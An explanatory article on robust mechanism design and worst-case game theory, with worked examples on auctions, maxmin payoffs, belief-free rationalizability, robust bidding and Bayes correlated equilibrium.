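# Robust mechanism design: worst-case guarantees when beliefs are unknown in one-shot games

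## Games with private information, and why their predictions depend on beliefs

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-writer does not. For example, an auction house chooses a bidding procedure without knowing what a painting is worth to each collector, and an employer drafts a contract without seeing how hard the employee will work. The standard theory, which economists developed mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, assumes that the rule-writer knows what all the participants believe, including what they believe about one another. Robust mechanism design weakens that assumption. It studies the payoff that a set of rules can guarantee in the worst case the rule-writer cannot rule out. Much of the work concerns one-shot games, in which each participant acts once and then receives a payoff.

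### Mechanisms, information and equilibrium

A mechanism is the set of rules for a designed game. It consists of a set of actions for each participant and a function from the chosen actions to an outcome and payments. In a sealed-bid auction, the actions are bids, and the function determines who gets the good and how much each bidder pays. The designer is the person who chooses the mechanism, usually the seller in an auction. The fundamentals are the facts that determine payoffs, such as each bidder's value, which is the most she would pay for the good.

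In 1967 the game theorist John Harsanyi introduced a way to describe what players know about the fundamentals and about each other, which economists now call an information structure. It consists of the signals each player may receive and a joint probability for every combination of signals and fundamentals. In *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, Brooks and Du (2025) write θ for the fundamentals, sᵢ for player i's signal, and σ(s, θ) for the joint probability. Each player uses conditional probability to work out what her own signal implies about θ and everyone else's signals.

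A small case comes from Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*. Two bidders each have a value of 10 or 100 and know only their own. The joint probabilities are:

| | Bidder 2 has 10 | Bidder 2 has 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 has 10 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Bidder 1 has 100 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

A bidder with value 100 gives probability 2/3 to her rival also having value 100, because 1/3 divided by (1/3 + 1/6) is 2/3. A bidder with value 10 gives that event probability 1/3. The table also determines each bidder's beliefs about the other's beliefs. The bidder with value 100 thinks there is a 2/3 chance that her rival puts probability 2/3 on her having 100, and a 1/3 chance that he puts probability 1/3 on it. Every higher level of belief follows in the same way from the one distribution that both bidders share. The common prior assumption is that people start from the same probabilities and differ in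 their beliefs only because they have different information.

A strategy assigns an action to each signal a player may receive. Strategies form a Bayes Nash equilibrium if each player's strategy maximizes her expected payoff, given her information and the others' strategies. In a first-price auction with two bidders, the higher bidder wins and pays her own bid. If their values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the rival bids half his value, a bid of b ≤ 1/2 wins with probability 2b. A bidder with value v then expects a payoff of (v − b) × 2b, which is largest at b = v/2. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to bid half their values, and the seller earns 1/3 on average.

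Now suppose bidder 1 becomes convinced that bidder 2 believes her value is almost zero. She expects him to bid almost nothing, so she bids almost nothing herself. He still bids half his value, wins, and pays 1/4 on average. Revenue falls by a quarter because bidder 1's belief about bidder 2's belief has changed, even though both bidders' values and their beliefs about those values stayed the same.

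Some mechanisms avoid this dependence on beliefs. In a second-price auction with two bidders, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Her own bid determines whether she wins, but not the price she pays. Bidding above her value can only add purchases at a loss, and bidding below it can only lose her profitable ones. Bidding her true value is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other bidder does, so her beliefs don't matter. When a bidder's value depends on what the others know, theorists often fall back on ex post equilibrium, in which each strategy would still be a best reply if everyone's payoff type (the part of private information that affects payoffs) became public.

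The revelation principle lets a seller search over auctions without considering every set of actions she could invent. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism, in which participants report their private information, that has an honest equilibrium with the same outcome. In Myerson's proof, the seller asks each bidder for a value, computes what that bidder would have done in the original game, and carries out the result. A bidder who gained by lying to the seller could have gained in the original game by "lying to himself". In the first-price example, bidders in the direct version report their values, and the winner pays half of the value he reported. To build the direct mechanism, the seller needs to know the equilibrium strategies, and hence the beliefs behind them.

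### An auction that takes the whole surplus

When two bidders have independent values drawn uniformly from [0, 1], Myerson's optimal auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2, below which the seller keeps the good. With probability 1/2, exactly one bidder's value exceeds the reserve, and that bidder pays 1/2. With probability 1/4, both values exceed it, and the price is the lower value, which averages 2/3. Expected revenue is therefore 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, or about 0.42, while the higher value averages 2/3.

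*Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll 2018) changes only the distribution of values. With probability 1/2 the two bidders' values are independent as before, and with probability 1/2 they are equal, given by a single uniform draw. Neither bidder knows which case has arisen. The higher value now averages 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/12, and the seller can collect all of it. To do so, the seller asks each bidder to report a value, and the higher bidder wins and pays her report. Each bidder must also accept a side bet in which she receives 1 from the seller if the two reports match and pays 1 if they differ.

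An honest bidder gains nothing from the good, since she pays what it is worth to her. She also breaks even on the bet on average, because her rival has exactly her value with probability 1/2. She is therefore no worse off taking part than staying out, which satisfies the participation constraint. If she shades her report, the chance of a match drops to zero and she loses 1 on the bet, which is more than she could save on a good worth at most 1. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and the seller's expected revenue is 7/12, about 0.58.

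The bet works because bidders with different values hold different beliefs about the rival. With independent values everyone holds the same belief, so a bet that is fair to an honest bidder is equally fair to a liar. The same kind of bet works with Myerson's table. A bidder who reports 10 must pay 30 if the other reports 100 and receives 15 if the other reports 10. For a bidder whose value is 10, the bet has an expected value of zero. A bidder whose value is 100 but who reports 10 expects to lose 15 on it, which exactly offsets her expected gain from buying at a lower price. The seller earns 70 on average, the higher bidder's full expected value for the good. If the seller may never pay a bidder, the maximum drops to 66⅔.

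Brooks and Du retell Myerson's account of how he stumbled on the effect of correlated values. Northwestern University gave him $100 of computer time in the late 1970s, and he ran three two-bidder examples at 25 cents each. In the two with correlated values, the seller did as well as if the values had been public. Private information cost the seller money only in the example with independent values, and Myerson built his theory on independence.

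Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, worked out exactly when a seller can do this. For Bayes Nash equilibrium, the condition is roughly that the belief a bidder holds at one value is never a weighted average of the beliefs she would hold at her other values. Nearly any correlated table with a fixed, finite number of values meets this condition, as long as no bidder has more possible values than there are combinations of the others' values, whereas exact independence would be a coincidence. The theory therefore predicts full extraction nearly everywhere, but nobody observes it. Brooks (2026), in a lecture also titled *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, lists this mismatch among the field's persistent problems.

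Whether full extraction is possible for "nearly any" prior depends on which priors one counts. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, showed that the result relies on a family of priors that excludes some mixtures of its own members. If the family includes all such mixtures, and at least one prior under which people with the same beliefs about others can have different values, full extraction becomes the exception, because the bet cannot separate bidders who hold the same beliefs. The result also depends on when the participation constraint applies. The constraint above applies before the bidder learns the rival's report, and in Carroll's auction, half the time, both bidders lose 1. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that full extraction is impossible in general if no bidder may end up worse off after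 the fact.

### When the seller has the odds slightly wrong

Suppose the true chance of identical values is 0.4, the bidders know it, and the seller still thinks it is 0.5. Each bidder expects 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 from the bet and nothing from the good, so both stay out and the seller earns nothing. If the true chance is 0.6, both take part, and the seller loses 0.2 on each bet. The higher value averages 0.567, so the seller keeps 0.167 after the two bets.

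Revenue from the second-price auction with reserve 1/2 changes little with the match probability. When values are identical, the auction earns the common value if it exceeds 1/2 and nothing otherwise, which averages 3/8. When values are independent, it earns 5/12 on average. Its expected revenue is 0.400, 0.396 and 0.392 at match probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The side-bet auction earns more only if the true match probability is between 0.5 and about 0.545.

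Carroll adds that the side-bet auction requires the seller to be confident that the buyers share the assumed distribution, have no further information, and are indifferent to risk. He also notes that its discoverers meant it as a lesson about modelling and did not propose it for use. Myerson attached a "garbage-in, garbage-out" warning to his auctions, but observed that his optimal auction for independent values keeps bidders willing and honest even if the seller has the distributions wrong, because the densities do not enter the payment rule. The distributions affect only how much the auction earns.

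Brooks and Du consider and reject a mechanism in which bidders report their beliefs as well as their values and the rules adjust to those reports. To cover every possible pattern of correlation, the mechanism would need a menu of bets as rich as the theorist's own description of beliefs, and they doubt that real people could play it as the designer intended. If they are right, the equilibrium prediction is no longer credible once the mechanism is fully general.

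### Judging by the worst case

The standard source for this complaint is Robert Wilson's *Game-Theoretic Analyses of Trading Processes* (1987). Wilson argued that game theory is strong when it assumes that trading rules are common knowledge, since they usually are, and weak when it assumes the same of one player's probability assessment of another. He expected progress from "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge". Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, took up this programme by allowing bidders a much wider range of beliefs.

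A designer who gives up the single prior needs some other way to rank mechanisms. Leonid Hurwicz, a founder of the field, had suggested one in 1972, in a passage that Brooks quotes: if the organiser knows only which environments are possible, with no probabilities over them, maximin is a candidate. In symbols, the designer picks the mechanism M that attains

max over M of [ min over P in C of E_P(payoff from M) ],

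where C is the set of probability distributions the designer considers possible and E_P is the average under P. The inner minimum is the guarantee of M.

Let C contain every match probability from 0.4 to 0.6. The table includes a smaller side bet, which pays 0.225 on a match and costs 0.15 otherwise. These stakes are just large enough that bidders report truthfully and are willing to participate for every probability in C.

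| Seller's revenue | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side bet of 1 | 0 | 0.583 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Gentler side bet | 0.600 | 0.508 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Second-price, reserve 1/2 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.392 | 0.392 |

Worst-case reasoning therefore allows some side bets, but not those tuned to a single match probability. How well a bet does in the worst case depends heavily on how large a set of probabilities the designer has to consider. If C widens to every match probability from 0 to 1, bidders refuse the gentler bet whenever the probability is below 0.4, so its guarantee falls to zero, while the second-price auction still guarantees 0.375.

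The usual reference for why a reasonable person would use such a rule is Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1989. It starts from a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls, urn B holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, and a correct bet on a colour wins $100. People tend to be indifferent between the colours in either urn but prefer to bet on urn A. No single prior explains this, because both colours in urn B would need a probability below 1/2. A set of priors can explain it. If the share of black balls in urn B could be anything from 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour has a worst-case expected value of $30, compared with $50 for urn A.

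Their theorem states that a person ranks options by minimum expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors (one that contains every mixture of its members) exactly when their preferences satisfy five axioms. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options. Three of the axioms are routine: the person can rank all options consistently, small enough changes in probability do not flip a strict preference, and an option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The fourth, certainty-independence, is new. It requires that mixing two options with the same sure thing does not reverse their ranking, whereas ordinary expected utility requires this for mixing with any option. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, requires that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For example, tossing a fair coin to choose which colour to back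 in urn B gives a 1/2 chance whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50, while each bet alone is worth $30.

The theorem leaves a gap for mechanism design because it derives the set C from a person's preferences, and nothing in the axioms ties C to what a seller knows about bidders. Gilboa and Schmeidler mention another reading, closer to Abraham Wald's statistics, in which C is the list of distributions that might be true. Brooks concedes that the profession is "still struggling to justify maxmin", though maxmin has been productive. Carroll prefers to treat a good guarantee as a property worth knowing about a mechanism, whether or not anybody chose the mechanism by maximising the minimum. That reading seems safer because it assumes nothing about the designer's psychology.

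### Four things a designer may not know

Brooks lists information, fundamentals and equilibrium as things the minimum in a worst-case model can range over. Carroll's survey also includes the technology available to the participants. The match probability in the auction above represented beliefs, which are the main concern of the literature that followed Wilson.

Protection against uncertainty about beliefs gives no protection against uncertainty about fundamentals, such as the distribution of bidders' values, and vice versa. For example, a second-price auction with reserve price 1/2 gives every bidder a dominant strategy, but it never sells the good if both bidders' values are uniform between 0 and 1/2.

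The actions available to people may also be unknown. In Carroll's work on contracts, an employer knows only some of the ways a worker can produce output.

Finally, the designer may know the whole game and still not know which equilibrium people will play. Carroll's side-bet auction has a second equilibrium even when the seller has the match probability exactly right. If both bidders always report zero, the reports always match, so each collects 1 from the seller, and one of them also gets the good for free. Neither wants to deviate, because any other report loses the bet. The seller loses 2 instead of earning the expected 7/12. Myerson noticed a similar bad equilibrium in his own example and added that other optimal auctions for it avoid the problem. Theorists disagree on how to treat such cases. Bergemann and Morris let the designer pick the equilibrium, while Brooks and Du define a mechanism's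 guarantee by the equilibrium that is worst for the designer.

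## What one player can guarantee without knowing what the others believe

Like the designer, a player has to act without knowing what the others believe, and so without knowing what they will do. She can use worst-case reasoning to find the average payoff she can guarantee whatever they believe or do.

### The security payoff

In the game below, she chooses a row and her opponent chooses a column. The first number in each cell is her payoff and the second is his.

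| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Down | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

If she always plays Up she may get only 2, and if she always plays Down she may get nothing. She can guarantee a higher expected payoff by randomising. Suppose she plays Up with probability p. Her expected payoff is 2p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 4p if he plays Left, and 4p if he plays Right. As p rises, the payoff against Left falls and the payoff against Right grows, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at p = 3/4. Her expected payoff is then 3 whichever he plays.

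That 3 is her security payoff, or maxmin payoff: the highest expected payoff that any of her strategies guarantees. In the notation of Brandl and Brandt (2019), in *Justifying optimal play via consistency*, it is

max over p of [ min over q of pᵀMq ],

where M is the table of her payoffs, p her probabilities over rows and q his over columns. When she looks for the minimum she can ignore his mixed strategies. Her payoff against a mixture is an average of her payoffs against the columns in it, and an average is never below its smallest term. Her problem is therefore a linear program, which means maximising a linear expression under linear constraints. She maximises v subject to

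Σₐ pₐM(a, b) ≥ v for every column b,

with probabilities pₐ that are non-negative and sum to 1. The example has two such constraints, 6 − 4p ≥ v and 4p ≥ v.

A second linear program shows that she cannot do better. Suppose her opponent plays Left with probability q to keep her payoff as low as possible. Up then gives her an expected payoff of 4 − 2q and Down gives her 6q. The larger of these is smallest at q = 1/2, where both are 3. Her opponent can therefore hold her to 3, and no strategy of hers can guarantee more. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that the two programs always give the same value.

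A player can compute her security payoff from her own payoffs alone, but to find an equilibrium she would need her opponent's payoffs too. Equilibria are also harder to compute. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that computers can quickly solve the linear program that gives the security payoff, while no known method finds a mixed equilibrium as quickly in every two-player game.

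### Every equilibrium pays at least the security payoff

Suppose she plays p\* and the others play q\* in equilibrium. Let p̄ be her maxmin strategy and v her security payoff. Since p\* is a best reply to q\*, it gives her at least as much against q\* as p̄ does, and p̄ gives her at least v whatever the others play. Her equilibrium payoff is therefore at least v.

The argument also applies when players have private information. If v is the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee against every action of the others and every state of the fundamentals, and p̄ is a strategy that guarantees it, then in any Bayes Nash equilibrium she could ignore her signal and play p̄. Her equilibrium payoff is therefore at least v under every information structure. The same bound holds in every Bayes correlated equilibrium, because each one is the outcome of a Bayes Nash equilibrium under some information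 structure.

A player receives her equilibrium payoff only if the others play their part of the same equilibrium. Suppose two people each get 2 if both go left or both go right, and nothing if they choose differently. Each can secure an expected payoff of 1 by tossing a coin. If one plays the left equilibrium and the other plays the right one, both get 0, which is less than their security payoff.

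### When equilibrium pays no more than safety

The game in the table has a single equilibrium. If she plays Up with probability p, her opponent expects 6p from Left and 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p from Right, so he is willing to randomise only if p = 1/2. She is willing to randomise only if he plays Left with probability 1/2. Each expects 3 in equilibrium, and each can also guarantee 3, which he does by playing Left with probability 1/4.

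Her two strategies carry different risks, however. The equilibrium mix (1/2, 1/2) gives her an expected payoff of 4 if he plays Left and 2 if he plays Right, while the maxmin mix (3/4, 1/4) gives her 3 either way. By choosing the maxmin mix, she gives up a possible gain of 1 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If he plays his equilibrium mix, both strategies give her the same expected payoff.

The two payoffs are equal because of the game's structure. His equilibrium mix makes her indifferent between her actions, so every strategy of hers earns 3 against it, including the maxmin mix. The maxmin mix earns the same against Left as against Right, so it must earn 3 against each. Pruzhansky (2013), in *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games*, builds on his earlier finding that the same equality holds, under fairly general conditions, in larger games whose equilibrium gives every action some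 probability.

Harsanyi called such games "unprofitable" and held that rational players should use their maxmin strategies in them. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler discussed a game of this type in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972), a paper mainly about zero-sum games with several moves. According to Ismail's *Maximin equilibrium* (2014), they did not know what to recommend but found maxmin preferable. Aumann was firmer in 1985, in a passage that Hargreaves Heap and Seven quote: "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies."

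The argument for maxmin here is that she has little reason to play her equilibrium mix. If he plays his, she gets 3 whatever she does, and hers is special only because it keeps him indifferent, which doesn't benefit her. The argument against maxmin is that it is unstable. If he expects her to play (3/4, 1/4), Left gives him 4.5 and Right only 2.5, so he should drop his own cautious mix. If she expects his cautious mix, Up gives her 3.5 and Down 1.5, so she should drop hers. The two sides disagree about whether she has any grounds for predicting his play. A player with a well-founded prediction should use it, and maxmin appeals to a player without one.

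People in the laboratory follow neither equilibrium nor maxmin closely. In *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, Morgan and Sefton (2002) had subjects play two unprofitable games that differed in how risky the equilibrium strategy was. Neither strategy accounted for more than 53% of choices in either game. The results supported doubts about equilibrium as a prediction, but not the idea that players would turn to maxmin instead.

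### Caution against an opponent who is not an enemy

Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defended maxmin partly by imagining that the opponent moves second and has seen the player's choice. Daniel Ellsberg attacked this argument in 1956, as Brandl and Brandt recount. Players who move at the same time have no reason to imagine this. Brandl and Brandt offer a different defence for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a player never chooses an action that another beats in every case, and treats actions with identical payoffs as one action. Suppose also that a strategy she finds optimal in each of two games remains optimal for her when a coin toss decides which one is played. If she expects her opponent to behave the same way, she has to play a maxmin strategy.

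Outside zero-sum games, the opponent usually doesn't want to hurt her, and maxmin play can produce odd results. In the next game, both players have the same three actions, and the table shows the row player's payoff.

| | Share | Take | Spoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Take | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Spoil | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Share guarantees 2. Any probability on Take or Spoil lowers the payoff against an opponent who plays Spoil, so Share is the only maxmin strategy. Two cautious players who both choose Share get 5 each, while the only equilibrium, in which both choose Take, gives them 3 each. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that mutual maxmin play can be strictly better for both players than every equilibrium, and that this remains true under small changes to the payoffs. Such games exist whenever both players have at least two actions and one has at least three. The theorem about equilibrium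 payoffs still holds, because it compares them with the guarantee of 2, not with the 5 that two cautious players earn.

### What the rationality of others adds

A player has little reason to fear that her opponent will play Spoil, because Share pays the opponent more whatever she does. The rationalizable actions are those left after repeatedly deleting every action that is not a best reply to any belief about which remaining actions the others will play. An action is never a best reply exactly when some other action, or a mixture of actions, pays strictly more whatever the others do. In the game above, Spoil is deleted first, and then Share, because Take now pays more than Share against both remaining actions. If a player knows that her opponent reasons this way, her guarantee rises from 2 to 3, which she secures by playing Take. But if both players reason this way, they get 3 each instead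 of 5.

In the first game, the same knowledge rules out no actions, because Up is a best reply to Right, Down is a best reply to Left, and each of his columns is a best reply to one of her rows. Down is therefore rationalizable, but it gives her a payoff of 0 if she guesses his column wrong. Rationalizability limits what an observer should expect to see, but it protects a player only if she then considers the worst case over the other players' surviving actions.

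Ismail shows that adding a single action for each player can spoil the guarantee. Adapted to the first game, his example gives both players a third action, Trick. Whoever plays Trick gets 0, and an opponent who plays anything else loses 0.1. Trick is now the only maxmin strategy, with a guarantee of 0, although the old equilibrium still exists and still pays 3. Deleting irrational actions does not help, because Trick is a best reply to Trick. Ismail's remedy is to start from a pair of strategies as if the players had tacitly agreed on them, and to have each player consider only deviations that would benefit the opponent. If the agreement is that both play their old maxmin mixes, an opponent who switched to Trick would cut her own payoff from 3 to 0, so the player can disregard that deviation and count on 3 again. However, a player who knows nothing about her opponent has no reason to assume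 such an agreement.

### Private information without probabilities

When players have private information, what a rational opponent will do also depends on what he thinks is possible. Suppose two firms each decide whether to invest. Investing brings a firm 10 if both invest and 3 if it invests alone, and waiting brings in nothing. Each firm knows its own cost of investing. Firm A's cost is 5, so it gains 5 by investing if firm B also invests and loses 2 if B waits. If A knows nothing about B, the most it can guarantee itself is 0, by waiting.

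Bergemann and Morris (2017), in *Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness*, extend the deletion process to such cases. An action survives for a given type of player if it is a best reply to some conjecture about the fundamentals and the others' types and actions. The conjecture may put weight only on fundamentals and types that the player's type considers possible, and on actions that have survived so far for those types. The probabilities that a type attaches to these possibilities do not affect which actions survive.

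If A knows that B's cost is 2, then B gains at least 1 by investing, whatever A does. B will therefore invest, so A is sure of 5 if it also invests. Now suppose each firm thinks the other's cost may be either 2 or 5. For a firm with a cost of 5, investing is a best reply to the belief that the other will invest, and waiting is a best reply to the belief that the other has a cost of 5 and will wait. Neither action can be ruled out, so A's guarantee drops back to 0, even if A initially gave only a 1% chance to B's cost being 5. If A relied on that 1% estimate, it would invest and expect at least 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 3 − 5 = 4.93.

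The 1% is ignored because the players may know more than the observer's model allows for. Bergemann and Morris show that the surviving actions are the ones that could occur in equilibrium if the players had received additional information. According to the lecture slides *Informational Robustness and Solution Concepts*, the only limit on that information is that it cannot make a player believe something she had considered impossible. This approach still assumes equilibrium. *Informational Robustness of Common Belief in Rationality* (2021) assumes only that the players are rational, believe each other to be rational, and so on, which suits a player who sees no reason to expect anyone's forecast of the others to be right.

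A player's beliefs can also be a range of probabilities, which is less precise than one exact probability but more informative than none. *Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors* (Kajii and Ui, 2004) models each player as having a set of priors. When she receives a signal, she updates each prior by Bayes' rule, keeps all or some of the results, and judges each action by the most pessimistic of those she keeps. According to a project summary in KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, players apply this pessimism to the fundamentals but not to one another's actions.

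Suppose each firm thinks that the chance of the other having a cost of 2 is between 0.2 and 0.6. Firms with a cost of 2 always invest. If those with a cost of 5 wait, then investing at a cost of 5 has an expected payoff of 7π − 2, where π is the chance of meeting a low-cost firm. The worst case is −0.6, so waiting is an equilibrium choice. In a second equilibrium, every firm invests, and A is sure of 5 only if B follows the same equilibrium. If B would instead wait at a cost of 5, A's investment is worth −0.6 in the worst case. An equilibrium of this kind therefore protects a player against mistakes about the fundamentals but not about the other players' strategies.

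The same project also found that people who judge bets by the worst case refuse to bet against each other exactly when their sets of priors overlap. Consider a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. A buyer who puts the chance of rain between 0.5 and 0.8 will pay at most 0.5 for it. A seller who puts it between 0.3 and 0.6 will want at least 0.6, so they do not trade. If the seller's range were 0.3 to 0.4, both would accept a price of 0.45.

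Aghassi and Bertsimas (2006), in *Robust game theory*, define a robust-optimization equilibrium without using probabilities over the fundamentals. Players know only a set of possible payoffs, and each maximises her lowest payoff over that set, given the others' strategies. Every ex post equilibrium is also a robust-optimization equilibrium, since a strategy that is a best reply in every state also has the highest minimum payoff across states. The reverse is not always true. If the firms know only that costs are 2 or 5, it is a robust-optimization equilibrium for firms with a cost of 5 to wait, because investing could lose them 2. It is not an ex post equilibrium, because a firm that waited and then learned that its rival had a cost of 2 would wish it had invested.

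In a finite game with bounded payoffs, a robust-optimization equilibrium always exists, while an ex post equilibrium may not. A player's worst-case payoff is the lowest of several payoffs that are each linear in the player's own probabilities, so it is concave in those probabilities. Any mixture of two best replies is therefore also a best reply, and the fixed-point argument used to prove that ordinary equilibria exist still applies. As in Kajii and Ui's model, the guarantee depends on the others playing their equilibrium strategies.

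### Bidding without knowing the rival's bids

The maxmin criterion sometimes gives a player no guidance. If a bidder in a first-price auction values the good at 100, her rival may outbid her at any bid up to 100, and then she gets nothing. All these bids therefore guarantee zero, and the criterion ranks them equally. Assuming that the rival is rational does not change this if he may value the good more than she does.

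Knowing just her rival's average bid is enough to break the tie. Suppose it is 20. Since bids cannot be negative, he bids more than b with probability at most 20/b. A bid of b above 20 therefore guarantees her an expected payoff of (100 − b)(1 − 20/b), which is largest at b ≈ 45, where it is about 31. Gretschko and Mass (2024), in *Worst-Case Equilibria in First-Price Auctions*, study a related case in which bidders know only the mean of their competitors' values. They find an essentially unique worst-case equilibrium, which is efficient, meaning that the good goes to the bidder who values it most.

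A bidder who doesn't know even an average can judge each bid by its largest possible loss compared with the best bid in hindsight, rather than by its lowest payoff. If she wins with a bid of b, she may have overpaid by up to b, because her rival could have bid zero. If he narrowly outbids her, she has missed a profit of up to 100 − b.

| Her bid | Largest loss if she wins | Largest loss if he outbids her | Larger of the two |
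|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 70 | 30 | 70 |

A bidder in a first-price auction values the item at 100 and does not know what her rivals will bid. Her loss is the difference between what she earns and the most she could have earned had she known their bids. If she bids b, she can lose up to b by bidding more than she needed to, or up to 100 − b by being narrowly outbid. The larger of these is smallest when she bids 50, half her value. If she can randomise, she can reduce her largest expected loss to 100/e, or about 37, by drawing her bid from between 0 and 63 with density 1/(100 − b). If the highest rival bid m is below 63, she then expects to earn 63 − m, which is 37 less than the 100 − m she could have earned.

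Half of one's value is also the equilibrium bid in the earlier example with two bidders and uniform values, but the equilibrium bid changes with the number of bidders. With nine rivals whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, it is nine tenths of one's value. Against rivals who bid that way, a bidder with a value of 1 is certain to win by bidding 0.9 but wins only about once in 200 auctions by bidding 0.5, so someone who has reason to expect many competitive rivals should not bid half her value.

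In *Robust Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, Kasberger and Schlag (2024) therefore have the bidder first rule out the environments that she believes will not occur, then look for a bid that does well in all the others. If the bidder above is sure her rival will bid at least 40, she can overpay by at most b − 40 with a bid of b, so her best bid rises to 70 and she can lose at most 30. If she is also sure he will bid no more than 60, her best bid is 60 (assuming she wins ties), and she can lose at most 20.

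In their 2017 version, Kasberger and Schlag measured the loss against what the bidder could earn if she knew the others' value distributions and bidding functions. She would then know the odds of each rival bid, but not the bid itself. When she can rule nothing out, this milder comparison still leads her to bid half her value. The best payoff at known odds is a maximum of linear functions of those odds, so the loss is convex in them and largest when the rival's bid is certain.

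In data from laboratory experiments and from the field, Kasberger and Schlag's bids outperformed those of the real bidders. This is good evidence that their rule is useful to people who bid with poor information. But a bidder with correct beliefs about her rivals would, by definition, do at least as well on average as any rule.

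## Predictions that hold whatever the players know

An economist studying a game from outside may know the payoffs and the probability of each state of the fundamentals, but she usually cannot see what the players have learned. Brooks and Du point out that a house buyer learns from listings, tours, market research and introspection, which is far too much to write down as a list of signals. Bergemann and Morris asked what the economist can still predict if she assumes only that the players are in equilibrium given whatever they know.

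### Obeying a mediator

Imagine a mediator who knows the state θ and every player's signal, and who privately recommends an action to each player. The recommendations can be random, and they can be correlated across players. The signals come from a baseline information structure σ(s, θ), which contains only what the economist is sure the players know. Let μ(a, s, θ) be the joint probability of the recommended actions, the signals and the state. This distribution is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if its signals and states have the baseline probabilities σ(s, θ) and if no player gains by disobeying while the others obey:

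Σ μ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, s, θ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0.

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions, and the sum is over those actions, the other players' signals and the states. The inequality must hold for every player i, signal sᵢ, recommended action aᵢ and alternative action a′ᵢ.

If there is only one possible state, this is the correlated equilibrium that Aumann introduced in 1974. With several states, it is weaker than earlier definitions for games with private information, because the mediator knows the state even if no player does. In *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, Bergemann and Morris (2013) acknowledge that it is weaker and that the mediator's knowledge looks contrived, but the theorem below depends on that knowledge.

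Bergemann and Morris (2016) prove in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* that the Bayes correlated equilibria are exactly the outcomes that can arise in a Bayes Nash equilibrium when the players observe their baseline signals and possibly more information.

Every such outcome satisfies obedience. In an equilibrium where the players have extra information, a player with signal sᵢ chooses aᵢ only if switching to another action a′ᵢ would not raise his expected payoff given what he knows. This remains true on average over all the extra information that leads him to choose aᵢ, so he would still choose aᵢ if he knew only his signal and the recommendation aᵢ.

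Conversely, any distribution μ that satisfies obedience is the outcome of a Bayes Nash equilibrium when the players' extra information is the recommendations themselves. The obedience inequality makes it a best reply for each player to follow his recommendation if the others follow theirs, so obeying is an equilibrium, and its outcome is μ. The argument is again the revelation principle, with recommendations to the players in place of reports from them.

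With the theorem, nobody has to check information structures one by one, which would be impossible because they can have any number of signals. When the actions, signals and states are finite, the obedience conditions are a finite list of inequalities, each linear in the probabilities μ. Any expected payoff is also linear in μ, so two linear programs give its lowest and highest values over all information structures. Every value in between is also possible, because a mixture of two distributions that satisfy the inequalities also satisfies them.

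### One firm deciding whether to invest

*Information Design*, a survey of the field by Bergemann and Morris (2019), gives an example with a single firm. A good state and a bad state are equally likely. Investing pays x in the good state, with x between 0 and 1, and loses 1 in the bad state. Staying out pays nothing. A firm that knows only these odds expects (x − 1)/2 from investing, which is negative, so it never invests.

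Let p_G and p_B be the probabilities that the firm invests in the good and the bad state. A recommendation to invest is worth following if

½ p_G x − ½ p_B ≥ 0, or p_B ≤ x p_G.

A recommendation to stay out is worth following if x(1 − p_G) ≤ 1 − p_B. The first condition, p_B ≤ x p_G, already implies this second one, because it gives 1 − p_B ≥ 1 − x p_G > x − x p_G. The possible pairs (p_B, p_G) therefore form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (x, 1).

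The first corner is the outcome when the firm learns nothing, and the second is the outcome when it learns the state. At the third, the firm always invests in the good state and invests with probability x in the bad one. If x = 0.5, the state is good with probability 2/3 after a recommendation to invest, so the expected payoff from investing is 2/3 × 0.5 − 1/3 = 0, just enough for the firm to obey. The overall probability of investment is (p_G + p_B)/2, so it can be anything from 0 to (1 + x)/2, which is 0.75 when x = 0.5. A government that controlled what the firm learned and wanted to maximize investment would choose the third corner, hiding part of the truth from the firm.

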